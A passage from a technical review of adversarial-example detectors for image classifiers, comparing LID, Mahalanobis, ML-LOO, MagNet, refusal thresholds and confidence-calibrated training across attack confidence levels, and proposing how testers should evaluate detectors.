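| ML-LOO | 0.767 (9%) | 0.953 (60%) | 0.996 (89%) |

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues helps test whether low-confidence examples are inherently hard to detect, as these results seem to suggest. Using the same ResNet, they trained the detectors on the Carlini–Wagner attack without mixing confidence levels. They don't give the kappa for that experiment, but it was almost certainly 0, because the density and dropout detector had exactly the same AUC and catch rates on those images as on the kappa = 0 images above. The next table compares how the detectors did on the low-confidence test after training on each set.

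| Detector | Trained at kappa = 0 | Trained on kappas from 1 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.990 (55%) | 0.445 (0%) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.962 (57%) | 0.641 (1%) |
| ML-LOO | 0.995 (86%) | 0.711 (12%) |

With the right training set, all three detectors caught more than half of the low-confidence examples at a 1% false positive rate. The features therefore contain enough information to separate many of these images from natural ones. Changing the training set changed only the rule that the logistic regression learned.

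### Transfer from one attack to another

A rule learned at kappa = 0 also works on other attacks that stop near the boundary. Yang and colleagues took the detectors trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack and tested them on five other attacks. One was JSMA, which changes pixels two at a time until the label changes. The table gives the AUC for each attack, with the AUC of a detector trained on that attack in brackets.

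| Attack in the test | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.990 (0.990) | 0.962 (0.981) | 0.992 (0.994) |
| Boundary Attack | 0.991 (0.990) | 0.964 (0.967) | 0.994 (0.997) |
| JSMA | 0.984 (0.986) | 0.957 (0.941) | 0.984 (0.981) |
| PGD, mixed budgets | 0.763 (0.812) | 0.818 (0.813) | 0.879 (0.953) |
| FGSM | 0.610 (0.972) | 0.730 (0.770) | 0.796 (0.997) |

Training on a different attack barely reduced detection of DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and JSMA. These attacks search for adversarial images in different ways and don't all minimise the same distance, but they all tend to stop just past the decision boundary.

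LID and ML-LOO lost much of their AUC on FGSM, which doesn't stop at the boundary. The Mahalanobis detector lost little, but it had not done well on FGSM even when trained on it. At a 1% false positive rate, none of the three detectors caught more than 7% of the FGSM images.

The lower PGD scores are harder to interpret. The density and dropout detector again has identical results in two places, which indicates that the PGD images in this test came from the mixed budgets and included many low-confidence images. The Mahalanobis detector did as well on them after training on Carlini–Wagner images as after training on PGD images, so the change of attack doesn't explain its lower score. The change did lower ML-LOO's score considerably.

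### Why a mixture might fail

The training range may explain part of the poor detection at kappa = 0, since Yang and colleagues trained only on values of 1 and above. It can't explain all of it, because every detector did better at kappa = 50, which is much further outside the range. The detectors also did poorly on the low-confidence PGD test, which was inside its training range. Lu, Chen and Yu included kappa = 0 in their training mixture, and their LID detector still lost half of its catch rate. Including it may have helped, since their AUC at kappa = 0 was 0.842, compared with 0.445 for Yang and colleagues, but the two teams also used different networks.

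Confident examples may also dominate the fit. Logistic regression minimises the total error over the training set, so it can misclassify a small group of images if that improves its results on a larger one. In Lu, Chen and Yu's mixture, only one adversarial image in five had a kappa of 0, while three in five had a kappa of 20 or more. This explanation fits their CIFAR-10 results well, because the mixed detector lost accuracy only on the less confident examples, but it fits Yang and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner results less well. If the LID and Mahalanobis detectors had misclassified a minority of images to catch the majority, they should have done well on the mixture as a whole, but their AUCs on it were only about 0.65 and 0.64.

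A conflict between the features of low- and high-confidence examples would explain those poor results better. At kappa = 0, adversarial images are less confident than most natural ones, and at kappa = 50 they are more confident. Any feature that follows confidence therefore moves in opposite directions at these two settings, as the dropout measure did for Ma and colleagues. Such a feature gives little help between them, where Yang and colleagues deliberately matched the confidence of natural images. A logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, which can only be positive or negative, and training on the mixture seems to have produced the sign that works for confident examples.

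Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, found that the most useful layers can differ between attacks too. Their detector, BATER, uses a network with random weights, so the same image produces slightly different activations on each pass. At each layer, it measures how far the distribution of these activations is from that of training images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, PGD images differed most from natural ones in the layers near the output, while Carlini–Wagner images differed more in some layers near the input. Li and colleagues therefore test how well each layer separates natural from adversarial images, automatically select the best ones, and fit a logistic regression to them. Layers selected for one attack might work poorly for the other.

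A larger kappa or PGD budget increases perturbation size as well as confidence, which complicates all of these explanations. The size of the test perturbations can't explain why LID's AUC at kappa = 0 fell from 0.990 to 0.445, since they were of the same kind in both cases. But the training images differed in both confidence and perturbation size, so the detectors could have learned to detect large perturbations.

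Newer experiments on transfer also gave mixed results. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a baseline that is probably the Mahalanobis detector was trained on FGSM and PGD images from a ResNet-18. It caught 51% of Carlini–Wagner images, but 80% to 90% of images from three other unseen attacks. The baseline's precision figures imply a false positive rate of about 8% or 9% in each case, so a change of threshold doesn't explain the gap. The paper's own method caught all the Carlini–Wagner images after the same training, at a false positive rate of about 5%.

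The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* was trained only on PGD but transferred well to Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack and two other attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) reports good transfer between FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner images for detectors that use features of the image itself. So training on few attacks doesn't always limit a detector to catching those attacks, and much depends on whether its features change in the same direction for different attacks.

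Training on many attacks is a common precaution, but success on those same attacks doesn't show that the detector will work on others. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each attack separately, but only to check whether one detector can handle several known attacks. To test transfer, it trains on attacks that have full access to the classifier and tests on attacks that don't, and then does the reverse. Success on a mixture also doesn't show that the detector will catch low-confidence examples, because even a mixture of ten attacks may contain few examples near the boundary.

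### A neural network as the detector

A detector can also learn its own features. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small neural network to an intermediate layer of a classifier and, with the classifier's weights fixed, trained the network to tell natural from adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 80% (guessing would give 50%) for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

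Neural detectors trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones, while those trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on large ones. LID and ML-LOO, by contrast, failed on FGSM after training at kappa = 0. A likely reason for the difference is that a larger perturbation gives a neural detector more of the same pattern to recognise, whereas raising the confidence can reverse the features that LID and ML-LOO rely on.

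Training on the harder attack wasn't always better, however. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to other attacks, while those trained on BIM transferred fairly well to DeepFool. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, by contrast, a detector trained on the L2 version of DeepFool was between 81% and 88% accurate on all five attacks tested, while one trained on FGSM was only 61% accurate on that version of DeepFool.

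Small perturbations can also make training fail. On the ImageNet classes, a detector trained on an L2 version of BIM with a small budget did no better than guessing. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget was 78% accurate on the small perturbations, so they were detectable even though training on them had failed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the optimiser can get stuck when the patterns are very subtle.

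Carlini and Wagner had similar difficulties in their re-test. This detector caught 99% of the images from simple attacks but only 81% of those from their own attack, with a 28% false positive rate. That was their best result after trying different optimisers, settings and starting weights. They had attached the detector after the first block of layers, but Metzen and colleagues had found that a later position worked best for DeepFool, so one might have worked better for the Carlini–Wagner attack too.

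Two simpler neural detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined take only the image as input. After training on Carlini–Wagner images, both caught about 98% of new ones on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they could catch 70% only with a false positive rate of 40%. The training and test images came from the same attack, so a mismatch between attacks can't explain the poor CIFAR-10 result. Either the pixels contained too little evidence of the attack, or the detectors didn't learn to recognize it.

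## Refusing uncertain predictions and combining two checks

If a detector misses errors near the decision boundary, the classifier can refuse to make low-confidence predictions, giving no label when its margin is too small. An attacker then has to push the image further into the wrong class, where a detector of unusual features may catch it. The rule also rejects some natural images, since many of them lie near the boundary. It does not stop confident errors, so a detector still has to catch those.

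### SafetyNet's refusal rule

Lu and colleagues added such a rule to SafetyNet. They divide the second-highest class probability by the highest and refuse to label the image if the ratio is above a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 0.25, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.39, or a top probability of about 80% when two classes have nearly all the probability.

They tested the rule on images from attacks designed to fool both the classifier and SafetyNet's detector at once. For comparison, they ran the same attacks against Metzen and colleagues' neural detector. The table gives the share of images the rule refused, then the share of all attacked images that were mislabelled and still got through, first without the rule and then with it.

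| Attack | Refused, built against SafetyNet | Got through SafetyNet | Refused, built against neural detector | Got through neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (few pixels) | 43.58% | 19.7% → 9.9% | 3.98% | 20.7% → 19.7% |
| L2 | 53.96% | 18.7% → 7.3% | 5.50% | 12.3% → 11.6% |
| FGSM | 45.46% | 6.9% → 3.4% | 37.73% | 1.9% → 1.2% |
| DeepFool | 63.22% | 22.0% → 8.3% | 63.22% | 96.2% → 35.4% |

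The rule refused 7.22% of natural images, but some of those refusals were useful because the classifier is more likely to be wrong about an image with a small margin. It refused DeepFool images almost nine times as often as natural ones, but it refused the L0 images built against the neural detector only about half as often. These L0 images had an average top probability of 95.7%, almost the same as natural images, so a confidence threshold couldn't separate them. Lu and colleagues explain that an attacker can more easily keep a high confidence while fooling the neural detector than while fooling SafetyNet. Refusal therefore cut the errors that got through SafetyNet by about half or more, but barely helped the neural detector against the L0 and L2 attacks.

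On ImageNet, they used a more lenient threshold of 0.5, a margin of 0.69, and still refused 10.98% of natural images, because a classifier with 1,000 classes is less confident in its labels. The rule cut the share of DeepFool images that got through SafetyNet from 45% to 2.3%. The share fell only from 30% to 16% for the top-5 version of DeepFool, and from 25% to 23% for the L0 attack. DeepFool went from the most successful attack to the least successful, so an attacker would switch to L0.

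### Disturbing only the uncertain images

Refusing a prediction is excessive if the label is probably right. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2024) proposed a system that labels uncertain images instead of refusing them. If the top probability is below a threshold, the system adds random noise to the image, crops and resizes it, or compresses it as a JPEG, then classifies it again. Other images keep their original label.

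The proposal targets attacks that use only the classifier's labels, such as the Boundary Attack. These attacks locate the boundary by blending the original picture with one from another class and checking which label each blend gets. Two classes tie at the boundary, so neither can have a probability above 1/2. A threshold above 1/2 therefore makes the labels unreliable at the boundary, where the attacker needs them.

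The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for PopSkipJump, an attack designed to cope with random labels. The last column is the share of 100 images for which the attack failed to find a small enough change within 20,000 queries.

| Adds noise if top probability is below | Accuracy on natural images | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 71% |
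| 1 (always) | 82% | 71% |

With the threshold at 0.8, the system kept most of the protection and lost one point of accuracy instead of thirteen. The protection figures are rough because, with only 100 images, chance can easily shift them by five points. Some of the other results vary much more. On CIFAR-100, the share of failed SurFree attacks fluctuated between 47% and 94% as the threshold for JPEG compression rose.

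The system also treats any image the classifier labels with high confidence as harmless. An attacker who has the classifier's gradients can raise kappa to produce an image that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, without querying the system near the decision boundary.

### Reverse cross-entropy

The top probability can be an almost perfect detector or a useless one, depending on kappa. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2018) tested it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Flagging images with a low top probability gave an AUC of 0.995 against the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. With kappa at 10, the AUC was 0.000 because practically every attacked image was more confident than every natural one. They left out natural images that the classifier mislabelled, which raises the first AUC because those images more often have small margins.

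Pang and colleagues looked for further evidence in the probabilities of the classes other than the predicted one. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and computed their entropy, which is highest when they are all equal. For example, if the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy of the last two is 0.69, the maximum for two classes, but if it gives them 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.20.

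They then argue that a detector can use this entropy to force the attacker to move further from the original image. Suppose a classifier has three classes and assigns B and C equal probabilities on natural images of class A. The shortest route to class B raises B's logit above C's, which lowers the entropy, so the detector flags the image. To avoid this, the attacker has to keep B and C equal all the way to the boundary, where all three classes then have a probability of 1/3. The nearest undetected error is therefore further from the original and has very low confidence, so a refusal rule should catch it.

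To see how much further in a symmetrical example, suppose the three classes point in directions 120 degrees apart in the last hidden layer, and the image lies at a distance of 1 from the centre, in class A's direction. The nearest boundary is 0.87 from the image, and the three-way tie at the centre is 1 away. A confident misclassification as B that also gives A and C equal scores must lie along B's direction. If it is as typical of B as the original image was of A, it is 1.73 from the original. These distances are between activations, so the required change to the pixels could grow by a larger or smaller factor.

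The argument only works if natural images really do have level probabilities for the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues achieve this with a loss they call reverse cross-entropy:

loss = −(average of ln pᵢ over the wrong classes)

This is lowest when the true class has a probability of zero and the wrong classes have equal probabilities, so the trained network ranks the true class last. Reversing the sign of every logit before the softmax then ranks the true class first and keeps the wrong classes equal. Label smoothing, a common alternative, would also make the wrong classes equal, but it trains the classifier never to be fully confident in the right answer.

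Training with reverse cross-entropy didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 7.02%, compared with 7.13% after ordinary training. The table gives the AUC for three scores, with ordinary training before the arrow and reverse cross-entropy after it. Feinman and colleagues introduced the density score, and Pang and colleagues chose it for their final detector because it reflects both confidence and entropy.

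| Score | Ordinary Carlini–Wagner | Kappa = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.995 → 0.996 | 0.000 → 0.002 |
| Entropy of the other classes | 0.502 → 0.947 | 0.288 → 0.536 |
| Density | 0.953 → 0.982 | 0.754 → 0.918 |

The new training did not make the top probability useful at kappa = 10. The density score improved most at that setting and now worked at both settings. On MNIST, the result for entropy alone rose from 0.400 to 0.934 at kappa = 10, so the geometric argument fits the simpler images better.

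Pang and colleagues also tried an attack that aimed to raise the density score. On CIFAR-10, the training raised the average change this attack needed from 1.26 to 3.89 on the scale from 0 to 255, but it didn't prevent evasion. They describe the resulting noise as visible to a person, though it is only about half the 8/255 limit that many experimenters set. About 88% of the attacked images also reached at least the median density of the training images.

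### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Another way to make refusal work is to train the classifier so that confident errors are hard to find. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the classifier to label attacked images correctly and with confidence. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) argue that this doesn't produce sensible predictions for changes larger than the training budget, so an attacker can often find a confident error just outside it. They instead train the classifier to move towards an even split between the classes on attacked images. An even split is reasonable however far the image has moved, so the classifier can extend it to changes not used in training.

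Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. The other half consists of images attacked to raise the confidence in any wrong class, and their target is a mixture of the true label and an even split. The true label's share of the mixture is

(1 − largest pixel change / budget)¹⁰

If the perturbation is a tenth of the budget, this share is 0.35, and with ten classes the target probability for the true class is about 41%. At half the budget, the share is 0.001, so the target is almost exactly 10% for every class.

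After training, Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that refuses at most 1% of correctly labelled clean images. They then ran seven kinds of attack, including some that maximised the network's confidence in a wrong label, and kept the most confident result for each image. The table gives the error rate on CIFAR-10 among images that passed the threshold. All the attacks used in training had an L-infinity budget of 0.03. The Mahalanobis detector has its own threshold and protects a different network.

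| Attack and budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% | 94.1% |
| L-infinity, 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| L2, 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% | 90.6% |
| L1, 24 | 100% | 98.4% | 58.8% | 97.6% |
| L0, 10 pixels | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% | 49.8% |

The classifier generalised to other ways of measuring the change, where ordinary adversarial training was nearly useless. However, it was slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training on the attack used in training, and doubling that attack's budget defeated it almost completely. The method did much better on MNIST, where raising the L-infinity budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased its error rate only from 7.4% to 11.9%. The same increase raised the error rate after ordinary adversarial training from 1.7% to 100%.

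Confidence-calibrated training also had a lower error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 10.1% compared with 16.6% for adversarial training on the same mix of clean and attacked images. Refusing low-confidence predictions reduced these rates to 6.7% and 15.5%. The classifier also gave low confidence to images unlike any in its training set. When an attacker started from random noise and raised the confidence as far as possible, none of the resulting images passed the threshold, compared with 83% after ordinary training.

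### Bending the decision boundary

A designer can also change the shape of the decision boundary to make small perturbations easier to detect. *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (2021) relies on the observation that an adversarial example is more likely than a natural image to get a different label when the boundary moves. Its detector compares the original classifier with a second one that has a different boundary. On ResNet and VGG networks, it outperformed LID, the Mahalanobis detector and feature squeezing, especially when the perturbations were small.

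In *Small-Perturbation Adversarial Example Detection via Proactive Decision Boundary Bending*, Mu, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the classifier on perturbed examples so that its decision boundary bends in a chosen way, then measure whether the boundary near a new image is concave or convex. The same curve is convex from one side and concave from the other, which is presumably how the measurement separates an image that has just crossed the boundary from one that hasn't. They report that the method detects small perturbations better than earlier methods and also does well on larger ones. A small perturbation can still produce a confident error, so these results don't show how well the method would work at different values of kappa.

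### MagNet's detector and reformer

Some designers leave the classifier unchanged and use different parts of the defence for low- and high-confidence errors. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) rejects images that are far from natural ones and repairs those that are close. Both parts use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because Meng and Chen train it only on natural images, it should rebuild those accurately and other images less accurately.

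An image goes through three steps:

1. MagNet rejects the image if the rebuilt version differs too much from it. Meng and Chen set this threshold on natural images, at whatever false positive rate the operator can accept.
2. MagNet can also compare the classifier's probabilities for the two versions and reject the image if they disagree too much.
3. If the image passes, the classifier labels the rebuilt version, which should have lost any small perturbation.

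Comparing probabilities can miss changes in confident predictions because the softmax hides them. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a constant before applying the softmax. Dividing by 10, for example, reduces a margin of 10 to 1 and lowers the top probability from 0.99995 to 0.73, where further changes are easy to see.

Using both steps suits the Carlini–Wagner attack because a larger kappa usually requires a larger change to the image. The detector should reject high-confidence images and let low-confidence ones through to the repair step. Against attacks designed without knowledge of the detector, MagNet rejected or correctly labelled more than 99% of the MNIST images from nine of the ten attacks tested. It also did well on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 over a wide range of kappa.

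How the change is spread across pixels also matters. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes MagNet's detector as filtering out statistically significant perturbations and its repair step as correcting small ones. Both parts are less well suited to EAD, which concentrates its changes in fewer pixels. According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet was less effective against EAD than against Carlini–Wagner even when the attacker didn't know about the defense.

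Meng and Chen report that when the attacker knew MagNet's parameters, every attack image fooled the repair step. They proposed training several different autoencoders and choosing one at random, which raised accuracy from 0% to 80% against an attacker who couldn't predict the choice. Later that year, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner rejected the claim that MagNet was robust.

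### Stability under noise and ease of attack

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to find two checks that an attacker couldn't pass together. They started from two facts about natural images. Random noise rarely changes a natural image's label, but a deliberate attack can change it in a few steps. Their detector therefore flags an image in either of two cases:

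- **Too fragile:** Random noise changes the class probabilities too much.
- **Too secure:** A new attack on the image needs too many steps to change its label.

An image that has barely crossed the boundary should fail the first check because it is too sensitive to noise. If the attacker pushes it deeper into the wrong class to withstand noise, it should fail the second check because it is too hard to attack again. The second check is the reverse of Rottmann and colleagues' counter-attack, which flags images that are too easy to attack again. Both can work because the counter-attack targets images just past the boundary, while the second check targets images well beyond it.

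The detector caught about 98% of both PGD and Carlini–Wagner images on ImageNet when the attacker was unaware of it, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and a 5% false positive rate. Yu and colleagues then attacked the classifier and all the checks together, with a budget of 0.1. The table gives the catch rates for the PGD version of this attack at a 20% false positive rate. The learning rate controls how far the attack moves at each step.

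| Learning rate | Noise check alone | New attack towards a chosen class | All checks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59% | 21% | 49% |
| 0.03 | 13% | 65% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 72% | 61% |

As the adversarial examples became more resistant to noise, they looked harder to attack. At worst, the combined detector caught 49% of them, while feature squeezing caught almost none under the same conditions. At a 10% false positive rate, the combined detector's worst result fell to 26%.

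Combining checks raises the false-alarm rate. If two independent checks each flag 10% of natural images, together they flag 19%. To keep the total false-alarm rate the same, the designer has to loosen both thresholds. This is why the combined detector caught fewer adversarial images than the noise check alone at the lowest learning rate.

The two facts about natural images also held less well on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier could tolerate only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet classifier, and natural images were further from the boundary relative to their size. Yu and colleagues advise using the detector only where both facts hold. The detector is also slow. It takes about five seconds to check a natural image because it has to attack every one.

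### Errors that pass both checks

Yu and colleagues' two checks conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the boundary near an image is straight and the image is a distance t past it. Noise with a standard deviation of σ in each pixel value also has a standard deviation of σ in the direction straight back to the boundary. If t is 2.33σ, the noise will change the label only 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues' ImageNet classifier tolerated noise with a σ of 0.1, so to meet that standard an image would need to be only about 0.23 past the boundary. The noise would move a 224 by 224 pixel image by an L2 distance of about 39, but almost entirely in other directions.

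This explains how both natural images and adversarial examples can be stable under noise yet easy to attack. Real boundaries curve, so the attacker may have to go further than 0.23, but a range of distances can still satisfy both checks.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found such images. Their attack on Yu and colleagues' defense reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, within the original budgets, and the detector flagged none of the images. They also defeated Roth and colleagues' test of how logits shift under noise, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a budget of 8/255.

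Common attacks rarely produce these errors by accident. Tramèr and colleagues point out that Carlini–Wagner images tend to be less stable under noise than natural images, while PGD images tend to be more stable. A detector could therefore do well against both attacks and still miss every adversarial image whose stability falls in between. A refusal threshold doesn't solve this problem, because the classifier can be as confident on those images as on natural ones.

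An adversarial example can pass both checks and still differ from a natural image. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) created examples that could withstand small disturbances and fool region classification, a defence that checks the labels of points around the image. The distances from these examples to the neighbouring classes still differed from those of natural images, and a classifier trained on this information told the two apart with 90.4% accuracy. However, the researchers had designed the attack to defeat region classification, without trying to imitate the distances the new classifier measured.

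## Testing a detector across the range of confidence

Most published catch rates describe one attack at one setting. They leave open how the same detector would do on errors that are more or less confident, and detectors differ too much for anyone to guess. A tester can find out with detector-unaware attacks, which need access only to the classifier:

1. Finish training the detector and change nothing in it afterwards.
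2. Set the threshold once, using natural images that played no part in the training.
3. Attack one set of natural images at several target margins, starting just past the decision boundary and ending above the margins of nearly all natural images.
4. Save each attacked image as an ordinary image file and classify it again. Keep it only if the classifier labels the original correctly and the saved image wrongly.
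5. Report the catch rate at each margin, along with the number of images and the size of the perturbations.

### What each step guards against

An operator usually runs one detector and can't know which margin an attacker will choose. If the tester retrains the detector for every margin, each result applies to a different detector. When Lu, Chen and Yu tested the LID detector on CIFAR-10, it caught 89% of low-confidence examples after training on them alone, but less than 45% after training on a mixture.

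A tester who resets the threshold for each attack also relies on knowledge that the operator won't have. Testers should set the threshold on natural images that resemble the ones the detector will be used on. *VoteAlign* gives an example with GeoLID, a recent detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality. With a threshold set on ImageNet photographs to allow 0.5% false alarms, GeoLID flagged 57% of the natural images in EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures. A new threshold set on satellite pictures cut the false alarms to 0.2%, but the catch rate fell from 84% to 29%.

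The tester should base the target margins on the classifier's margins for natural images, because the same kappa can be a large margin for one network and a small one for another. The targets might be a value near zero and the lower quartile, median, upper quartile and 99th percentile of the natural margins. The middle levels matter because a detector that flags unusually low and unusually high confidence could still miss an adversarial example whose margin is typical of natural images. The tester should also measure the margin of each finished image, since an attack can overshoot its target or fall short.

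Attacks with a limited budget fail more often as the target margin rises, so the images that remain at the highest margin may be the ones that were easiest to push into a wrong class. To test every margin on the same set of images, the tester can use only the originals for which the attack succeeded at every margin.

An altered image that passes the detector does no harm if the classifier still labels it correctly. Carlini and Wagner found that one neural detector caught 98.5% of their attacked MNIST digits, and that the classifier correctly labelled half of the rest. Checking the classifier's label on the saved file matters most for images near the decision boundary, where rounding the pixel values can restore the correct label.

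Perturbation size is the hardest variable to control because it tends to grow with the margin. A tester can separate their effects by making all four combinations of small or large perturbations with low or high margins. Under a tight L-infinity budget, one attack can stop at the boundary to give a low margin, while another keeps going to give a higher one. For a large perturbation with a margin near zero, the tester can stop the Boundary Attack early. If the catch rate changes with the margin among images perturbed by the same amount, perturbation size can't be the reason.

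Testing a detector on images with random noise takes less work. Ma and colleagues trained their LID detector on such images, labelled as harmless, and a tester can use similar ones with any detector. If the detector flags natural images with random noise about as often as attacked images with changes of the same size, it is probably responding to the size of the change.

### One detector, three catch rates

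Yang and colleagues' ML-LOO, trained on a mixture of confidence levels, detected 12% of low-confidence examples and 87% of high-confidence ones at a 1% false positive rate. A tester would therefore report a detection rate of 87% using only high-confidence examples, 49.5% using equal numbers of each, and 79.5% using nine high-confidence examples for each low-confidence one. Each figure would be correct for its test set, but an attacker who used only low-confidence examples would evade the detector 88% of the time.

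The attacker's choice also affects how much an operator can trust an alarm. Suppose a service receives 10,000 natural images and 100 attacked ones. At a 1% false positive rate, the natural images cause 100 false alarms.

| Attacked images | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-confidence | 12 | 100 | 11% |
| Even mixture | 49.5 | 100 | 33% |
| All high-confidence | 87 | 100 | 47% |

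Even if the detector caught every attack, a 1% false positive rate would make only half of its alarms real, because natural images are a hundred times as common as attacks. To raise that share, the operator needs a lower false positive rate, and estimating a lower rate takes more natural images.

### How many natural images the threshold needs

In a test with 1,000 natural images, a 1% false positive rate means the detector wrongly flags ten images. The threshold that gives this rate depends on the few highest-scoring images in the sample, so it could change with another sample. If a fixed threshold flags ten of 1,000 new images, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%.

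*VoteAlign* addresses this with a stricter rule called Neyman–Pearson calibration. The designer chooses a target false positive rate and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, such as 5%. The threshold is then the lowest one that meets both conditions, assuming that the sample is representative of the natural images the detector will receive. For a 1% target and 1,000 images, only four images may score above the threshold instead of ten. With fewer than 299 images, no threshold can be guaranteed to meet both conditions, even one set at the highest natural score.

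For a target of 0.1%, the minimum rises to about 3,000 images. *VoteAlign* uses 50,000 to set the threshold and another 100,000 to measure the false positive rate. It also repeats the calibration with different samples of 3,000 images, and the measured rate ranged from 0.007% to 0.036%. With samples of 20,000 images, the rate stayed between 0.024% and 0.031%.

### Carlini and Wagner's reporting advice

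Carlini and Wagner end their study of ten detectors with recommendations for designers, and note that most of the papers they examined followed none of them. They recommend testing against the strongest known attacks. FGSM and JSMA are reasonable first tests, but most detectors that catch them fail against stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner also ask designers to show that an attacker who knows about the detector can't evade it.

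Carlini and Wagner ask designers to report the true positive rate at 1% false positives, preferably with a full ROC curve, and to test on more than MNIST. Some methods tested only on MNIST didn't give an accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, and others couldn't detect even FGSM there. They also ask designers to publish their code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors themselves, even after contacting the designers.

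These recommendations don't mention the range of confidence, and a designer can follow several of them and still miss a serious weakness. The attack that makes the smallest change isn't necessarily the hardest one for a given detector to catch. The Carlini–Wagner attack with kappa at 0 is strong because it finds very small changes, and the LID detector did very well against it on CIFAR-10. Yet 97% of the high-confidence adversarial examples that Athalye and colleagues made got past the same detector.

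### Testing a classifier that can refuse

A classifier that refuses uncertain predictions will do well in any test near the decision boundary, because it rejects the images there. In Pang and colleagues' tests, for example, a low top probability was an almost perfect sign of an attack at kappa = 0 but useless at kappa = 10. Such a classifier therefore needs to be tested on high-confidence errors. If a detector looks for unusual features, the test needs low-confidence errors as well as high-confidence ones, because the detector may miss adversarial images that differ only slightly from natural images.

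Standard attacks can make a classifier that refuses low-confidence predictions look safer than it is. PGD usually tries to lower the true class's probability, and its objective doesn't favor concentrating the rest on one wrong class. Suppose the classifier refuses any prediction below 60%. If an attack leaves the true class with 1% and two wrong classes with 50% and 49%, the classifier refuses the image. It would accept an image with 4% on the true class and 95% on one wrong class, even though the true class's probability is higher.

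Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot (2018) proposed a more suitable test, MaxConfidence. It searches within the perturbation budget for the image that maximizes the model's probability for any single wrong class. At most one class can have a probability above 1/2, so if the refusal threshold is at least 1/2, any wrong class that passes it must be the predicted label. The most confident error then passes every threshold that any other error within the budget could pass. Goodfellow (2018) notes in *New CleverHans Feature* that someone attacking a single image therefore doesn't need to know the threshold.

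The same set of attacked images can thus test every threshold from 1/2 upwards. This produces a success–fail curve, which compares the share of natural images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly with the share of attacked images that it accepts and labels wrongly. Lowering the threshold usually raises both shares.

No practical search is certain to find the most confident error, so testers often run several attacks and report the highest error rate. Goodfellow explains that this rate can be far lower than what an attacker could achieve. Suppose there are 100 images and 100 attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on only one image, different for each attack. The highest error rate of any single attack is 1%, but an attacker who tries them all and keeps the best result for each image succeeds on every image. Goodfellow calls this approach attack bundling and added it to CleverHans,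 a library of attacks.

Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks before using one. This assumption may be unrealistic if the attacker gets the original image only at the last moment or if the service bans accounts that send suspicious images. An attacker with their own copy of the classifier can avoid a ban by testing the attacks privately.

Stutz and colleagues combined bundling with attacks that maximise confidence when they tested their confidence-calibrated training. Their measure, confidence-thresholded robust error, is

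robust error = A / B

where B is the number of test images that the attacker can get past the refusal threshold with any label, and A is the number that the attacker can get past it with a wrong label. In both cases, the change must stay within the budget. If 80 of 100 images can pass and 20 of those can pass with a wrong label, the robust error is 25%. Natural images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence also count as errors, since the smallest allowed change is no change.

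A classifier could avoid errors by refusing nearly everything, so Stutz and colleagues first fix the threshold so that the classifier refuses at most 1% of correctly labelled natural images. They call this a 99% true positive rate because they treat natural images as the positive class, although for detectors it is usually called a 1% false positive rate. They don't report the AUC because it includes thresholds that would refuse far too many natural images.

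The table gives Stutz and colleagues' results on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. They ran seven attacks from a total of 84 starting points and counted each start as a separate attack.

| Training | Highest error from one attack | Second highest | Worst case for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 52.1% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 23.6% | 13.7% | 39.1% |

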